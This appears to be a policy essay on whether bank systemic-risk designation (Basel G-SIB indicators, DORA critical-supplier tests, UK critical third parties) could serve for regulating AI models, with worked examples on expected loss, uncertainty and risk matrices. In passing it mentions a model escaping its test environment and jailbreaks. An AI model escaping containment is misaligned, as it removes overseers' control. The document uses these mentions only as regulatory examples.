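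When a bank fails, it can't pay what it owes, and the authorities wind it up, sell it or rescue it. Supervisors may disagree about how likely that is, but they agree on what the event is. AI risk has no such single event. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on systemic risks from general-purpose AI and found 13 categories of risk, including discrimination, loss of control and warfare, and 50 contributing sources. They write that these risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually.

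A model therefore has no single likelihood of harm. A regulator would need a separate estimate for each kind of harm, and couldn't simply add the estimates together, because one fault might cause several harms at once. A yearly probability makes little sense for a gradual harm such as the loss of public trust, so the regulator would have to ask how fast the harm is growing.

Banks usually fail because of their own loans, investments and funding, which a supervisor can inspect. An AI-assisted attack depends on the attacker as well as the model. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008) that terrorists respond to defences, so the chance of an attack on a given target is not a fixed property of that target. Similarly, if Anthropic improved Fable's classifiers, some criminals would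 switch to an open model, so the likelihood of an attack using Fable would fall by more than the overall likelihood of an attack.

Banks also have decades of results to learn from, whereas a developer may replace a frontier model within months. But this advantage is limited because there are no data on defaulted G-SIBs, the banks that Basel designates, so supervisors have to extrapolate for them too.

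### What could stand in for the bank indicators

| Basel category | Closest counterpart for an AI model | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Capability and reach | A bank's size shows what would stop if it failed, while capability shows what a working model could help someone do |
| Interconnectedness | Services that rely on the same model | Different models can share a flaw |
| Substitutability | How quickly users could move to another model | Moving doesn't undo harm from misuse |
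| Cross-border activity | Countries where people use the model | Nobody can track every copy of published weights |
| Complexity | Tools and other AI agents connected to the model | Basel measures how hard a bank is to wind up, which has no close equivalent |

A bank harms others mainly when it stops functioning. An AI model can cause harm this way too, if an outage stops the services built on it, but an attacker can also use a working model to cause harm. The indicators used for banks fit outages much better than attacks.

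Interconnectedness has the clearest counterpart in AI. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes a "monoculture effect", in which hundreds of applications rely on one model and a single fault disrupts them all. Suppose ten banks use AI to approve payments, and each bank's model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. The chance that all ten banks have a fault in the same year is 1 in 10^20 if they use ten unrelated models, but 1% if they share one model and a fault affects every user.

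The average number of banks affected is 0.1 a year in both cases, so a regulator who calculated each bank's expected loss separately and added them up would get the same total. But the impact estimate has to cover the whole system, because ten banks losing their payments on the same day could do far more damage than ten separate faults.

Speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can lead to correlated failures even where the models differ, according to members of the AI Consortium, a group co-chaired by officials of the Bank of England and the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Members also noted that financial firms have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. An update could make a sound model faulty for every customer at once.

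Evidence on substitutability is starting to appear. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest suppliers of model APIs accounted for 54% of the relationships British financial firms described, and the three largest cloud suppliers for 79%. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the figures were 44% for models and 73% for cloud. Both shares rose, but The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys. Firms called many of their cloud relationships hard to replace, and only a minority had tested an exit plan.

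Substitutes also matter for misuse, because withdrawing a model protects few people if attackers can get equal help from another. A model with many close substitutes is therefore less important in both respects, unless the substitutes share its faults.

### Nothing that works like capital

A bank's capital absorbs losses whatever caused them. An extra 20 billion euros of it protects the bank's creditors against bad mortgages, trading losses or fraud. An AI safeguard works only against particular harms, so a classifier that blocks questions about viruses won't stop a model from escaping its test environment. A developer could hold money or insurance to compensate victims, but victims would receive it after the harm, and it can't make up for deaths.

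Bank supervisors can also adjust capital in small steps and estimate how much each step lowers the chance of failure. Nobody has a similar formula for estimating how much safety testing lowers the chance of harm from an AI model. An AI regulator could copy Basel's target of equal expected loss, but could not work out which duties would achieve it.

An AI regulator that copied only Basel's ranking would therefore have no measurable way to bring likelihood back at the next step.

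### Technology suppliers to finance

Cloud companies are a closer comparison for AI than banks are. Each sells a technical service that many customers depend on, so a failure can affect them all at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors designate such suppliers as critical.

European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out the test. A supplier must first meet all of these minimums, counting only services that support critical or important functions:

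- In at least one category of financial firm, such as insurers, its customers make up at least 10% of the firms and hold at least 10% of the assets.
- Its customers include systemically important banks (one global bank is enough, or three less important ones) and other systemic firms, such as a clearing house.
- In at least one category, 10% of firms either have no alternative supplier with enough capacity or would find it highly difficult to move.

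Supervisors then judge how badly an interruption would affect these customers and how much the customers depend on each other. The designation is based only on impact, because supervisors don't have to estimate how likely the supplier is to fail. It also builds on the bank ranking, since supplying a single global systemically important bank can meet part of the test.

The European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and markets, made the first designations in November 2025. Their *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The authorities say they used registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, and let each supplier respond before the final decision (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025).

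Britain's test sets no percentages and leaves more to judgement. Under HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Treasury can designate a supplier if it thinks a failure or disruption "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how essential the services are, and how many and what types of firms use them. Like the American law behind the MetLife case, the test uses "could" without specifying how likely the threat must be.

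The UK government announced in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* that Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would be the first four companies designated as critical third parties, from 13 July 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. Regulators oversee only those services the companies provide to the financial sector that are considered systemic.

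Supervisors have some evidence about how often technology fails, which they lack for AI catastrophes. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reports 3,383 major incidents in 2025, about 29% of them due to outside suppliers. One outage can lead many customers to file reports, so supervisors would have to group the reports by outage and supplier to get a failure rate. The EU wrote its criteria before these data existed, but the data suggest that likelihood could at least inform how closely supervisors watch each supplier.

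### Whether AI developers will join the list

Neither regime has designated a company that mainly develops AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is on both lists because of its cloud business. In Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* (2 December 2026), Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. An Irish central bank official expected a designation "sooner rather than later". Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the British Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to consider specific AI firms.

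Wide use alone wouldn't get an AI developer designated under DORA. Suppose 40% of the EU's banks, holding 60% of bank assets, used one developer's model. If they used it only to summarise documents, the service might not support a critical function. If they used it to approve payments but could easily switch to a rival's model, the developer would fail the substitutability condition. In the 2026 British survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in April that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, but CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the committee warned this could change rapidly.

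DORA also addresses a different danger from the AI Act's systemic-risk class. An ordinary model could qualify under DORA if most banks relied on it, but a model with exceptional hacking skills and no bank customers could not. In July 2026 the European Supervisory Authorities did warn, in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), that attackers could use frontier models to exploit weaknesses in shared infrastructure, but they asked financial firms to strengthen their defences. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement puts no new legal duties on AI developers and will affect them mainly through their customers' contracts.

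### Probabilities nobody knows

Multiplying probability by impact assumes that someone knows the probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where people can measure the probability, as a fire insurer does with records of many similar houses. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others. A new AI model's chance of enabling a biological attack is uncertain in Knight's sense.

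One reply is that people can't avoid using probabilities. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency rules acts as if they had assigned every outcome a probability. By this argument, a regulator who refuses to state a probability still acts on one. But Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described choices in which many people prefer betting on an urn with known contents to betting on one with unknown contents, in a pattern that no single set of probabilities can explain. Ellsberg didn't think these people were being unreasonable. A regulator could likewise have good reason to treat a 1 in 1,000 chance estimated from records differently from a guess of 1 in 1,000.

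### Extreme losses that dominate the average

Even knowing the probability of each size of harm may not give a regulator a usable expected loss. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing more than 100 million euros of harm, and the chance falls tenfold each time the amount rises tenfold. Harms between 100 million and 1 billion euros then add about 23 million euros a year to the expected loss, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount. The expected loss is therefore about 46 million euros a year if the regulator counts harms up to 10 billion, but about 115 million if it counts harms up to 10 trillion.

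Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that when there is little data on extreme outcomes, their estimated probability should fall only slowly as they get worse. Under his assumptions, the expected loss of human welfare then has no upper bound, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only under special conditions, including a welfare loss that grows without limit as people approach ruin. Robert Pindyck added in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the expected loss is finite if the welfare loss has a ceiling, and that strict policies can still be justified even if extreme outcomes are much rarer than Weitzman supposed.

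The critics are right that expected loss need not be infinite. But the choice of ceiling matters a lot for designation, because in the example above it more than doubles the result. A regulator who uses expected loss should publish the ceiling along with the cut-off.

### Ranking errors in risk matrices

Organisations that lack exact figures often use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of impact on the other. Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

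Suppose a regulator treats a yearly chance of harm as high if it is at least 1%, and the amount of harm as high if it is at least 1 billion euros. It rates a model green if neither is high, amber if one is, and red if both are. A model with a 0.9% yearly chance of causing 900 million euros of harm is green, although its expected loss is 8.1 million euros a year. A model with a 50% yearly chance of causing 1 million euros of harm is amber, although its expected loss is 500,000 euros a year.

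Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. AI risks tend to follow that pattern, with frequent small harms from widely used chatbots and rare large ones from dangerous capabilities. Cox also derived cell-colouring rules that prevent the worst errors, but comparing the numbers themselves is simpler if they are precise enough.

### Two models that expected loss can't rank

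Take two new hypothetical models, C and D.

| | Possible harm | Yearly chance | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50 billion euros | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 to 50 million euros |
| Model D | 1 billion euros | Between 0.5% and 2% | 5 to 20 million euros |

D's whole range lies inside C's, so their order is undetermined. C is certain to rank higher only if its chance is above 1 in 2,500, and certain to rank lower only if its chance is below 1 in 10,000.

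The regulator might try to settle the matter by choosing one figure from each range, but the result depends on how it chooses:

- If it takes the middle of each range in multiplicative terms (1 in 10,000 for C and 1% for D), the expected losses are 5 million and 10 million euros, so D ranks higher.
- If it treats every value in each range as equally probable, the averages are about 25 million and 12.5 million, so C ranks higher.
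- If it treats every doubling of the chance as equally probable, both come to about 11 million.

No data support choosing one of these methods over the others, which illustrates Knight's objection. An impact-only test with a cut-off of 10 billion euros avoids that choice and designates only C.

### The judgement inside an impact-only test

A test that leaves out likelihood still makes an implicit assumption about it. If a regulator designates C but not D because it wants to reduce expected loss, it must believe that C's harm is at least a fiftieth as likely as D's. If it puts the chance of D's harm at 1%, it must put the chance of C's at 1 in 5,000 or higher. A regulator can reject this reasoning if it considers one loss of 50 billion euros worse than fifty losses of 1 billion, for example because society could not recover from it. But it should then defend that view openly.

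The impact figure also depends on which scenarios the regulator considers. Someone could describe a chain of events in which almost any chatbot causes a war, and the regulator would have to judge that scenario too improbable in order to exclude it. MetLife's objection that FSOC had assumed an implausible insolvency was partly about whether a scenario was too improbable to count. The AI Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" excludes some scenarios without setting a numerical probability threshold.

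A minimum of this kind is much easier to apply than a ranking. To include C, the regulator needs evidence that a 50 billion euro harm is a realistic possibility, such as a test in which the model completes the hardest steps of an attack. It doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### When the duties lower the estimate

A likelihood test can also lead a regulator to remove the duties that keep a model's risk low. Suppose a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster is 1 in 500 without the extra duties that come with designation and 1 in 5,000 with them, and the regulator designates models whose chance is above 1 in 1,000. The regulator designates this model, and its chance falls to 1 in 5,000. At the next review the model is below the cut-off, so the regulator removes the designation. The developer then relaxes its safeguards, and the chance returns to 1 in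 500.

This problem could have arisen in banking. G-SIBs became less likely to suffer distress than other large banks, partly because they held more capital, so a test based on the probability of distress might have released them from the surcharge.

The regulator could instead estimate how likely harm would be without the duties. That is the right quantity, but nobody can observe it while the duties apply. Even the first estimate may be too low, because a developer may strengthen its safeguards before the assessment to avoid designation. A waiting period before removal, like the full year below the user threshold that the DSA requires, would slow the cycle of designation and removal but not stop it.

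Duties can also lower impact. The surcharge, for example, encourages banks to shrink. The problem is less serious in that case because supervisors can see in a bank's next annual figures that it is growing again, whereas an AI regulator might not learn that a developer had weakened its safeguards until after an attack.

### When every leading model passes

Designating models by impact alone doesn't help a supervisor set priorities if most leading models pass the cut-off. For example, if 30 models could each cause more than 10 billion euros of harm and the supervisor has enough staff to examine five closely each year, it needs another basis for choosing those five.

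The supervisor could raise the cut-off until only five models remained, but the other 25 would be just as dangerous. Basel avoids this problem by dividing designated banks into buckets, so a bank's impact still matters after it joins the list. An AI regulator could do the same if its capability tests distinguished between the leading models, but the benchmarks of 2025 no longer do this well.

Likelihood is more useful at this point, because mistakes do less harm. If the supervisor wrongly ranked C below D for examination, C would be examined later but keep all its duties. Under a joint test, the same mistake could release C from those duties altogether. The supervisor can also use evidence too weak to support a probability, such as a newly discovered jailbreak or a plan to publish the weights. Oversight under DORA already works similarly. The European Supervisory Authorities asked designated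 suppliers how they were managing the new dangers from frontier AI, and used the answers in their yearly risk assessment and in setting priorities for 2027.
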